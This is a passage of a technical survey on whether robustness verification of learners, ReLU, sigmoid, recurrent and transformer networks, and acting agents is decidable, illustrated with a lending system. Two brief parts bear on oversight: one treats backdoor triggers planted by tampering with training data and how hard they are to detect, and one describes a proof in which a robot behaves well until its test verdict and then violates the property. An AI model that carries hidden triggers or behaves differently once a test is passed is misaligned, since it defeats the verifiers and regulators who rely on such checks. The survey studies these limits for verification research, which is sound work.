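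Researchers later used the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, to ask whether an uncomputable loss makes robust learning impossible. A class of rules is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough random cases, will very probably return a rule whose error rate is close to that of the best rule in the class. The number of cases needed may depend on the required closeness and probability, but not on the distribution the cases are drawn from. Robust PAC learning uses robust loss instead of ordinary error.

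In both definitions the learner is a mathematical function that need not be computable. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues therefore introduced computable PAC learning, in which the learner must be an algorithm that always stops and the rules it returns must always answer. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) combined computability with robustness and proved several results about the combination, which I will call robust learning by an algorithm.

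One of their theorems shows that robust learning doesn't require a computable robust loss. For some class of rules and type of perturbation, an algorithm can learn the class robustly, even when no rule in it is perfect, but no algorithm can compute the robust loss of every rule on every case. This loss is uncomputable even though an algorithm can always check whether one input is a perturbation of another.

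The construction arranges inputs in rows, one for each logical formula. The first cell in a row stands for the formula, and the other cells stand for possible proofs. The formula's cell may change into the cell of any valid proof of that formula, and every proof cell may change into the formula's cell. Each rule approves all rows before some row a, and row a up to some cell b. To compute this rule's loss on the formula in row a, an algorithm would have to determine whether the formula has a proof beyond cell b, which is undecidable.

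But the learner can ignore every rule that stops partway along a row. Perturbations never leave their row, so a rule that gives a whole row the same decision is automatically robust there, and its loss is easy to compute. Some rule of this kind is always at least as good as any other in the class. A bank could similarly consider only rules that don't use the free-text field, so that it would never have to check whether changes to the text affect a decision.

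Another of their theorems is less encouraging. An algorithm can learn a certain class in the ordinary sense, and a learner that needn't be computable can learn it robustly, but no algorithm can learn it robustly when no rule is perfect. This is true even though, as before, an algorithm can check whether one input is a perturbation of another.

The proof uses three cases, A, B and C, for each logical formula. A makes up half of the data and B a sixth, and the correct decision for both is to approve. C makes up the remaining third, and the correct decision is to refuse. The perturbation sets are as follows:

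- U(A) contains A and an infinite list of extra inputs, one for each possible proof.
- U(B) contains only B.
- U(C) contains C, B and the extra inputs that stand for valid proofs of the formula.

B belongs to U(C), so no rule can be right about both B and C. If the formula has no proof, the best rule refuses B and C, approves everything else, and has a robust error of 1/6. If the formula has a proof, that proof's input belongs to both U(A) and U(C), so no rule can be right about both A and C either. The best rule then approves everything and has a robust error of 1/3.

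Any rule whose error is within 0.1 of the best must therefore refuse B if the formula has no proof and approve B if it has one. If an algorithm could learn this class robustly, we could find out whether the formula has a proof by running the algorithm on every possible sample of the required size and seeing which decision about B is more probable. But no algorithm can determine this for every formula. A learner that needn't be computable avoids this problem because its output can depend on whether the proof exists.

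A computable robust loss isn't enough for robust learning either. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner describe a class that has one, but that no algorithm can learn robustly if it must return a rule from the class and no rule in the class has zero robust loss. If some rule does have zero robust loss, learning is possible provided that an algorithm can list the rules and that neither the class nor its pattern of non-robust inputs is too complex. The learner can try the rules one at a time and stop at the first with zero loss on the sample. This search always ends because such a rule exists. When no rule has zero robust loss, the learner can't determine whether a later rule would be better than those it has tried.

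The perturbations in these counterexamples are defined using proofs or running times of machines, and a lender has no reason to define small changes that way. The counterexamples show that general theorems about robust learning need extra assumptions before they apply to algorithms, but not that training a robust lending rule is impossible.

There is still no complete account of which classes an algorithm can learn robustly. For ordinary learning with two possible decisions, researchers have found a computable measure of a class's complexity that is finite exactly when an algorithm can learn the class. The 2024 paper proposes a robust counterpart and proves that, if an algorithm can list the perturbations, the counterpart must be finite for an algorithm to learn the class robustly. It also proves that a finite value isn't enough. In *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025),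 Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner later characterised which classes an algorithm can learn when there are more than two possible decisions, such as approve, refuse and refer, but only finitely many. Their result is for ordinary rather than robust loss.

Research on how much data robust learning needs has mostly left computability aside. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), for example, assumes access to a procedure that returns a rule with the lowest possible robust loss on any sample, and builds its learning method on that procedure. The 2024 results show that for some classes no algorithm can do this, even when the loss of each rule is computable.

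## One-pass neural networks: decidable in most cases, but expensive

The undecidability proofs so far all rely on programs that can simulate an arbitrary machine, and a one-pass network can't do this. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines such a network as a stack of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list. A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a fixed number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Three such units are enough to compute the larger of two numbers, because

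max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

A one-pass network performs the same number of operations on every input, so it always stops. A fixed network can't simulate a machine for n steps when the income is n dollars, because higher incomes would require more operations. A ReLU network also can't simulate a machine for as many steps as the denominator of a debt-to-income ratio, because it can only add, multiply by constants and compare with zero, which isn't enough to compute the denominator from the ratio. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to one-pass ReLU networks, even though there are infinitely many of them and each accepts infinitely many inputs. This argument doesn't cover networks that loop.

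A one-pass network also reads a fixed number of inputs. If a lender wants it to use the free-text field, another program must first turn the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a guarantee about the network doesn't cover that program.

### Splitting a ReLU network into linear cases

A verifier can't try every real number in a range, but it can use the fact that a ReLU unit behaves in only two ways. The unit is active and returns z when z ≥ 0, and it is inactive and returns 0 when z ≤ 0. Once we assume one case for every unit, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and the assumptions are linear inequalities.

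Suppose a lender's network reads an applicant's income a and debt d, both in units of $10,000, and approves the application if the score

s = max(0, a − 3) − 2 max(0, d − 1) − 1

is at least 0. An applicant with an income of $45,000 and a debt of $10,000 has a score of 0.5. Let U(x) allow both amounts to change by up to $1,000. A violation would be a pair of numbers with 4.4 ≤ a ≤ 4.6, 0.9 ≤ d ≤ 1.1 and s < 0. The two units give four cases:

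| Income unit | Debt unit | Score | Lowest score in U(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | a − 2d − 2 | 0.2 |
| Active | Inactive | a − 4 | 0.4 |
| Inactive | Active | 1 − 2d | No such application in U(x) |
| Inactive | Inactive | −1 | No such application in U(x) |

None of the cases contains a violation, so the decision is robust. If the amounts could change by up to $2,000, the case with both units active would contain a violation, because an income of $43,000 and a debt of $12,000 give a score of −0.1.

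A network with k units gives at most 2ᵏ systems of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve each system efficiently. The decision is robust if no system has a solution, and any solution is a violation. The method works only if linear inequalities can describe U(x), as they can when each input has a permitted range. With more than two possible decisions, the verifier repeats the search for each alternative.

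The same method can decide whether a network is robust on an infinite set of cases S, a question that is undecidable for always-answering programs in general. The verifier uses two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, and adds inequalities requiring that x is in S and x′ is in U(x). It then looks for a solution in which the copies return different decisions. Two copies have 2k units, so there are at most 4ᵏ systems to check.

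The number of cases grows very quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLU units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. To avoid listing them all, the algorithm starts with one system for the whole network, lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, and corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when these corrections fail. Many units never need splitting, like the income unit in the example, which is active throughout U(x). The paper proved several properties of the networks, including robustness at certain inputs.

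### Why the worst case is expensive

A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is called polynomial growth. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it quickly. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them. The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have such evidence.

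For ReLU networks, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether a decision is robust is coNP-complete. An algorithm can decide both questions, but only violations are known to have short evidence in every case. This resembles the asymmetry for programs in general, where violations can be confirmed but robustness can't. Unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt, no proof system can supply short, quickly checkable evidence for every robust decision.

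Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, but both halves of their proof had gaps. To show that the problem is in NP, they proposed guessing an input and running the network on it to check for the required output. This works only if the guessed input has a limited number of digits, and they gave no reason why a suitable input that short must exist.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) instead guess whether each unit is active or inactive, using one bit per unit. Solving a single linear program then shows whether the guess leads to a solution. They also recover the missing limit on digits, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution that is short to write down. They first published these repairs in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

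The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Small groups of units, called gadgets, carry out the logic:

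- not(x) = 1 − x.
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 if all three are 0.
- and adds up the results of the m clauses, so it returns m only if every clause is true.
- bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange's example is the formula (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃). If x₁ and x₂ are 1 and the other inputs are 0, all three clauses return 1 and the sum is 3. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives a sum of 3 and makes every bool gadget return 0.

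The bool gadget is necessary because the network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause returns 1 even if the formula can't be satisfied. Katz and colleagues originally used max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and required a result between 0 and ε. But this gadget returns 0 at ½, so it doesn't exclude that input. They corrected this half of the proof in a later version.

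The translation shows that it is hard to decide whether a network can produce a given output. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Adrian Wurm uses a variant of this network that applies directly to robustness. When all inputs are 0 or 1, its output is the number of true clauses. For any other input, rounding the values to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If every input is ½, the output is 0.

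Suppose a lender refuses an application when this output is above m − ½. Let x be the application in which every input is ½, and let U(x) contain all applications with inputs between 0 and 1. The lender approves x. If some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, the corresponding application is in U(x) and the lender refuses it. If no choice does, the output never exceeds m − 1 and the lender approves every application in U(x). The decision on x is therefore robust exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. The same argument works however small U(x) is, because we can rescale the inputs.

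Simplifying the networks doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that questions about a network's possible outputs remain NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with a single hidden layer and one output. They also remain NP-hard if every weight and bias is 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The questions become easy if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has, because this also limits the number of cases.

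Nobody would train a network to encode a logic puzzle, so these results don't show that a lender's network is hard to verify. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian as evidence that hard networks aren't just rare exceptions that depend on exact weights. Soltanalian added independent random noise to every weight and bias, and showed that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the resulting networks, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Training doesn't produce networks in this way either, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

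### Other questions about the same networks

Other properties of ReLU networks besides robustness are also decidable. Wurm uses a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag about statements that combine linear inequalities with "for every" and "there is". All such statements about real numbers are decidable, and the number of alternations between the two phrases determines how hard they are to decide. These levels of difficulty form the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level consists of NP and coNP. It resembles the arithmetical hierarchy, but it classifies decidable problems by how much computation they require.

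A lender might want to know whether raising an applicant's income can ever lower their score, or whether changing only a protected attribute can change the decision. Wurm proves that ruling out either problem is coNP-complete, and so as hard as checking robustness. The same is true of checking that a secret input, such as the applicant's religion, has no effect on the output. A trained network will often fail this test by an amount too small to matter. But if the test instead allows small differences between the outputs for two groups of applicants, Wurm can only place the resulting problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

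Hidden triggers are harder to rule out. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that a particular combination of values in three optional fields gets every application approved. To find such a trigger, a verifier must decide whether some combination leads to approval no matter how the other fields are filled in. If the values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time method can solve it, even with calls to a robustness verifier.

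Some detection methods search over all real numbers instead of just the permitted values so they can use gradients. Wurm gives an example in which such a search finds a trigger at ½, although neither permitted value, 0 or 1, is a trigger.

If the weights are uncertain, for example because analogue hardware stores them imprecisely, the verifier must multiply unknown weights by unknown values, so the inequalities are no longer linear. Wurm shows that deciding whether some weights within the tolerances can produce an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is decidable, but researchers believe it is harder than NP. The result holds even for networks without activation functions, which are easy to verify when the weights are known, and even when the tolerances are very small. However, the proof requires the network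 to use some weights in two places, as image-processing networks often do.

Wurm's paper is a September 2026 preprint. He says that he used Claude, a language model, to help draft arguments and that he checked every proof himself. The paper's results have therefore had less independent scrutiny than the proof that ReLU verification is NP-complete.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. A sigmoid unit returns σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and a tanh unit has a similar curve from −1 to 1. Neither curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, so a verifier can't split these units into linear cases.

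Whether another exact method exists is connected to a problem the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical terms such as "for every". He asked whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements also use the exponential function, and nobody knows the answer.

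Sigmoid networks are decidable too if there is an algorithm that decides whether any first-order statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function is true. Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and it does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verisig* that questions about sigmoid networks can be turned into statements of this kind by rewriting each unit's equation y = σ(z) as (eᶻ + 1)y = eᶻ.

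Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid and tanh with a less common function called NLReLU, which returns ln(max(0, z) + 1). If an algorithm could verify all such networks, it would also give a solution to Tarski's problem. The main step combines the functions to obtain the natural logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

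σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. With this identity, one can express multiplication and a restricted form of the exponential function, and Macintyre and Wilkie had already proved that these are enough.

The equivalence with Tarski's problem is thus proved only for networks that may use NLReLU, which supplies the term ln(1 + x). Isac and colleagues hope to remove this requirement. For now, verifying networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units might be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer.

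Ivanov and colleagues also proved that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable if each input has a fixed range, whatever the answer to Tarski's problem. The proof assumes, among other things, that e raised to the power of each bias is a rational number. They call their assumptions mild, but this one excludes every rational bias except 0, and therefore almost every bias that a computer would store.

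The exact problem is difficult only in borderline cases. Suppose a network approves scores of at least 0, and U(x) gives each input a range. If the lowest score in U(x) is negative, a search that tries more and more fractions as input values will eventually find a violation. If it is positive, the verifier can keep dividing the ranges into smaller pieces and calculating a lower limit for the score on each, until all the limits are above 0. The two procedures can both run forever only if the lowest score is exactly 0.

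We can avoid this problem by loosening every constraint by a small positive number δ. The verifier then either correctly reports that there is no violation or reports that the loosened constraints have a solution. This is called δ-decidability, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that it is achievable for sigmoid networks because a computer can calculate the sigmoid function to any required precision. For the lender, the loosened question is roughly whether the score can fall below δ rather than 0. If it can't, the decision is robust. But a score that can fall below δ may still never reach 0, so the verifier will fail to certify some robust decisions with very small margins.

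Loosening every constraint also allows a small error in each unit, and these errors can grow from layer to layer, so deep networks may need a very small δ. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a simpler version, with a tolerance only on the final output, is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. Allowing a small error therefore removes the uncertainty about decidability, but verification can still take impractically long in the worst case.

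### Networks with fixed precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so a network running on a computer has finitely many possible inputs. Every property of its decisions is therefore decidable in principle, even if it uses sigmoid units, but trying all the inputs is rarely practical. A network that takes just three 32-bit numbers has 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible inputs.

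A guarantee for the network that actually runs has to account for rounding. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies ReLU networks with rounding, which it calls quantised. If linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs, as they do for robustness within fixed ranges, finding a violation is NP-complete, just as it is for the exact network.

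The problem can become harder if the constraints refer to individual bits. A 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues showed that one such problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that some of these problems are much harder than any problem in NP. According to Alsmann and colleagues, the added difficulty comes from the more expressive constraints, but many readers wrongly attributed it to rounding itself.

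Their own results show that the difficulty also depends on how the precision is specified, not only on the constraints. With bit-level constraints, the problem is NP-complete if the network's numbers are already stored at the required precision. It becomes PSPACE-complete if the network comes with exact weights and a separate instruction such as "use 1,000,000 bits". That instruction adds only a few characters to the problem's description, but each input could then be a million bits long, too long to count as short evidence.

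The PSPACE-complete result covers fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. It also covers floating-point numbers, which store a power of two separately, if the number of bits for this power is fixed. For floating-point numbers in general, Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, which allows exponentially long evidence, but its exact complexity is unknown. If a bank verifies a network at the 16-bit or 32-bit precision it already uses, the number of bits is fixed and the PSPACE-complete result applies.

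The table lists the main results. "Exact" means that the network calculates without rounding.

| Network | Question | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU | Is there a violation? | NP-complete | Katz and colleagues; repaired proof by Sälzer and Lange |
| Exact ReLU with a fixed limit on the number of units | Is there a violation? | Solvable in polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| Exact ReLU | Can a higher income lower the score, or a protected attribute change the decision? | Proving that it can't is coNP-complete | Wurm |
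| Exact ReLU | Is there a hidden trigger with values from a finite list? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Wurm |
| ReLU with uncertain weights | Can weights within the tolerances produce an unsafe output? | Decidable, as hard as solving polynomial systems over the real numbers | Wurm |
| Exact sigmoid or tanh | Is there a violation? | Open; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Exact, combining ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU | Is there a violation? | Open; equivalent to Tarski's problem | Isac and colleagues |
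| Exact sigmoid | Is there a violation if every constraint is loosened by δ? | Decidable | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Fixed-precision ReLU | Is there a violation of linear constraints? | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Fixed-point ReLU with the precision given separately | Is there a violation of bit-level constraints? | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |

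## Recurrent networks, transformers and systems that act over time

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to one-pass networks because they perform the same number of operations on every input. Many other AI systems have no fixed limit on how many operations they perform. A recurrent network applies the same layers once for each item in a sequence, a language model runs once for each token it writes, and an agent may keep acting until someone switches it off. Robustness can be undecidable for systems like these, but only if both the length of the run and the amount of information carried from one step to the next are unlimited.

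A lending system that may run for any number of steps but has only b bits of memory, including its place in the program, has at most 2ᵇ different states. If it hasn't stopped after 2ᵇ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same steps forever, which a verifier can detect. Suppose instead that memory is unlimited, but every run ends after T steps and each step applies the same ReLU network. T copies of the network in a row form a one-pass network, which a verifier can split into linear cases as before.

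Numerical precision counts as memory here, because a single number with unlimited digits can store a whole tape.

### A narrow network applied repeatedly

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that a very small network can simulate any Turing machine if each output becomes the next input. The network takes four numbers between 0 and 1, returns four such numbers, and has at most four units in each layer. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's head, another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third is working space.

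The tape is a string of 0s and 1s, and the network stores it as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this encoding for recurrent networks in the early 1990s. The tape "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Tapes that start with 0 become numbers from 0.25 to 0.5, and tapes that start with 1 become numbers from 0.75 to 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, two ReLU units are enough to read the first symbol u from the number x:

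u = max(0, 4x − 2) − max(0, 4x − 3).

For 0.8125 this gives 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. Removing that symbol leaves 4x − 2u − 1 = 0.25, which encodes the remaining tape, "0". To write a symbol v at the front of a tape, the network computes (x + 2v + 1)/4. Ordinary binary wouldn't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number and no continuous function can return 0 just below it and 1 just above it.

In verification, a perturbation set usually contains every number in a range, and most of those numbers don't encode a tape. For example, 0.625 doesn't, because its first digit in base 4 is 2. The simulation could do anything on such a number, including produce a violation unrelated to the machine. The network can't solve this by first converting every number into a valid encoding. ReLU networks are continuous, and the valid encodings have gaps everywhere, so a continuous function from a range into them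 must send every number to the same encoding.

Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number to detect invalid inputs instead. Before each simulated step, the network computes an error that is 0 if the next digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. For 0.625 the error is 0.5. The fourth number is the largest error so far, so it stays positive once the network has read an invalid digit. A verifier can then ignore any run in which this number is positive.

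Suppose a lender repeatedly applies such a network to four scores and refuses the application if the scores ever enter a certain region. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some application in a given range will ever be refused. This is true even when the range contains a single application, so the difficulty comes from the length of the run, not the size of the perturbation set.

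The construction needs exact arithmetic. Each time the network removes a symbol, it multiplies a number by 4, so an error of ε grows to 4ᵏε after k removals. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 symbols of tape. Bournez and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that verification is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs. Developers already impose this restriction on some networks that they apply repeatedly.

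### Rice's theorem for recurrent networks

In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Evgeny Dantsin and Alexander Wolpert proved that every non-trivial extensional property of recurrent networks is undecidable. They used a very broad definition of a recurrent network, the "RNN machine", which takes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and may return another sequence. For a lender, the input could be an applicant's monthly income and spending over the past year.

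The machine has an endless row of registers, each of which is empty or holds a whole number of any size. Four of its instructions come from the abacus machine, a simple model of computation. They stop the machine, set a register to 0, increase a register by 1, or decrease it by 1. If an increase or decrease is impossible, for instance because the register to be decreased already holds 0, the machine jumps to another instruction. Three further instructions perform the operations of a neural network: they add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, or apply ReLU to every entry. The machine stores a fraction's sign, numerator and denominator in three registers, so −3/4 becomes 1, 3, 4.

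The proof shows that an algorithm can translate between RNN machines and Turing machines:

1. Number all finite sequences of vectors 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each RNN machine then computes a function on whole numbers, as a Turing machine does.
2. Translate each RNN machine into a Turing machine that computes the same function. This is possible because the vector instructions are ordinary arithmetic on fractions.
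3. Translate each Turing machine into an RNN machine. Abacus machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, and an RNN machine has all the abacus instructions.

If a verifier could decide some non-trivial extensional property of RNN machines, we could decide the matching property of Turing machines by translating each one into an RNN machine and running the verifier on it, which Rice's theorem rules out.

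The third step does not use the three neural-network instructions, so the theorem is about general-purpose programs that can also do vector arithmetic. A deployed recurrent network is much more limited. Its memory is a fixed list of numbers with a fixed number of bits each, it performs the same calculation for every item in the sequence, and it usually stops when the sequence ends. If the list has 100 numbers of 16 bits, the network has 2¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹, possible states. Its robustness is therefore decidable, though checking the states one by one is impractical. Dantsin and Wolpert note that their theorem does not rule out algorithms for restricted classes of networks.

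Their main example of an extensional property is robustness, which they define as continuity. A machine is robust if, for every input x on which it stops and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that its outputs on x and x′ differ by less than ε whenever x′ is within δ of x and the machine stops on x′. For a system that only approves or refuses, this means all inputs close enough to x get the same decision as x.

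This is weaker than what a lender needs, because δ can be as small as we like. Suppose a system reads a debt-to-income ratio r as an exact fraction and approves if 2r² < 1. The threshold is √½ ≈ 0.7071, which isn't a fraction, so every input is some distance from it and the system is continuous everywhere. But it approves a ratio of 0.70 and refuses one of 0.71, so it isn't robust to changes of 0.01.

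Dantsin and Wolpert suggest three ways to measure the distance between two input sequences:

- For small changes to the numbers, both sequences have the same length, and the distance is the largest difference between corresponding vectors.
- For deletions and insertions, the distance is 1 − ℓ/m, where m is the length of the longer sequence and ℓ is the length of the longest sequence that can be obtained from both by deleting items. If one month is missing from a twelve-month history, the distance is 1 − 11/12 = 1/12.
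- For both kinds of change together, each deletion or insertion has a fixed cost, replacing one vector with another costs the difference between them, and the distance is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into the other.

Continuity works well with the first of these measures but not with the other two. Under the deletion-and-insertion distance, no other sequence is closer than 1/13 to a twelve-month history. With any smaller δ, the continuity condition compares the history only with itself, so it holds automatically. Sequences of every length have such a δ, so every machine is continuous, the property is trivial and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply to uniform continuity, which Dantsin and Wolpert mention as an alternative and which requires the same δ for all inputs. Long sequences can be very close together, so some machines fail this stricter condition.

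When the distance combines both kinds of change, even uniform continuity places no constraint on deletions and insertions, because we can choose a δ smaller than the fixed distance each one adds. A lender who cares about missing months should therefore specify how many may be missing and include the resulting histories in U(x).

### Transformers and texts of any length

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can make verification undecidable even without a loop. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. An encoder reads a whole text and returns one result, such as *approve* or *refuse*. It first turns each token (a word or part of a word) and its position into a vector. Each layer then uses an operation called attention, which, for every position, scores all positions and averages their vectors, weighted according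 to the scores. The number of layers is fixed, but the text can have any length, so longer texts provide more memory and computation.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether an encoder accepts at least one text. Sälzer and colleagues proved that it is undecidable for the encoders that theorists usually study, which use exact numbers and attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions.

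Their proof uses a puzzle about tiles in a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The rules specify the first and last tiles, and which types of tile may be next to or below each other. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a valid triangle of some size exists, because the rows can record the successive states of a Turing machine's tape.

If we write a triangle of tiles as text, row by row, a four-layer encoder can check it. Two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the text. The third compares the tile with its neighbours, including the one directly below, which is n places later if the tile's row has n tiles. The fourth collects the results.

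The encoder accepts at least one text if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The text contains the whole record of the machine's run, so the encoder only has to check that record and never simulates the machine.

Checking robustness at x is a satisfiability question, namely whether some text in U(x) gets a different decision from x. Satisfiability also reduces to robustness. Suppose a lender refuses an application exactly when an encoder accepts its text, and the encoder rejects "car repair". Let U(x) contain every text that differs from x by one token changed, added or removed. Repeated edits can turn any text into any other, so the lender's system is robust on all texts only if it gives them all the same decision. Since it approves "car repair", it would have to approve every text, which means that the encoder accepts none. Satisfiability is undecidable for these encoders, so robustness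 on all texts is too. Robustness at "car repair" alone is decidable, because a verifier can try every one-token edit.

Sälzer and colleagues showed that satisfiability remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but becomes decidable if the number of bits is fixed. In a very long text, an encoder with a fixed number of bits cannot distinguish all the positions, so one can cut parts of the text without changing the result. If the encoder accepts at least one text, it therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so a verifier has only finitely many texts to try.

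The fixed-precision problem is in NEXPTIME if the positional information repeats at regular intervals, as it often does in practice. The problem is NEXPTIME-hard if this information can take any form.

The undecidability and hardness proofs don't cover softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and is the usual form in deployed models. Whether similar results hold for softmax is an open question. The proofs also don't rule out existing transformer verifiers, which are incomplete and so may fail to certify a robust decision.

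### Systems that keep acting

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take an input and return an output, but a robot or an agent may act indefinitely. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a similar theorem for such systems. Their robot repeats a cycle forever. In each cycle it reads one of finitely many situations, carries out at most a fixed number of instructions, and either responds or idles. A run is the infinite sequence of situations and responses, and a robot has a property if all its possible runs have it.

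A lending agent that handles a stream of applications fits this model if income has an upper limit and there is no free-text field. Suppose the property to verify is that the agent never gives different decisions to two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar. For any machine M, we can build an agent that puts every application on hold while it simulates M, a few steps in each cycle. If M halts, the agent starts to decide applications with an income threshold of $50,000, so in some run it refuses an applicant who earns $49,999 and approves one who earns $50,000. The agent therefore has the property exactly when M runs forever.

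The general theorem covers every property that some robots have and others lack, if the property meets two conditions. If a run lacks the property, it must still lack it after we add a period of idling at the start. If a run that consists only of idling lacks the property, it must still lack it after we add any other activity at the start. When idling violates the property, the proof uses a robot that behaves well while it simulates M and idles forever if M halts. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that these properties aren't even confirmable.

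The theorem assumes that the robots have unlimited memory or can pass the simulation to an outside computer that has it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann proved a similar theorem in an earlier report, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021), and acknowledged that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption in practice.

For robots with limited memory, they proved a different result about a module that predicts whether one robot's message to another will have some property, such as being legal. No module that a robot has enough memory and time to run can be right about all robots, because a robot could run the module on itself and then send a message of the opposite kind. The program C uses the same idea when it does the opposite of what a verifier predicts. The result doesn't rule out a module that needs much more memory or time than any of the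 robots have.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen proved that no verifier is right about every robot, even if it tests the robot as well as reading its program. The verifier chooses which situations to present, watches the responses, and after a finite time gives a verdict of yes or no on whether the robot always satisfies some property. The result holds even if the verifier isn't an algorithm. The robot in the proof satisfies the property until the verdict, then starts to violate it if the verdict is yes and never violates it if the verdict is no.

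This proof doesn't need unlimited memory, but the robot must be able to find out the verdict. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a regulator who keeps the verdict secret. Keeping it secret may be difficult in practice, because a lending agent that begins to receive real applications has presumably passed its test.

### Whether the theorem applies to deployed language models

A deployed language model has a fixed vocabulary, precision and context window (the most text it can process at once). In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue that any such model is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, a machine with finitely many states that produces output as it reads. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to a language model on its own. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens, the number of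 possible full windows is finite but enormous, at 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

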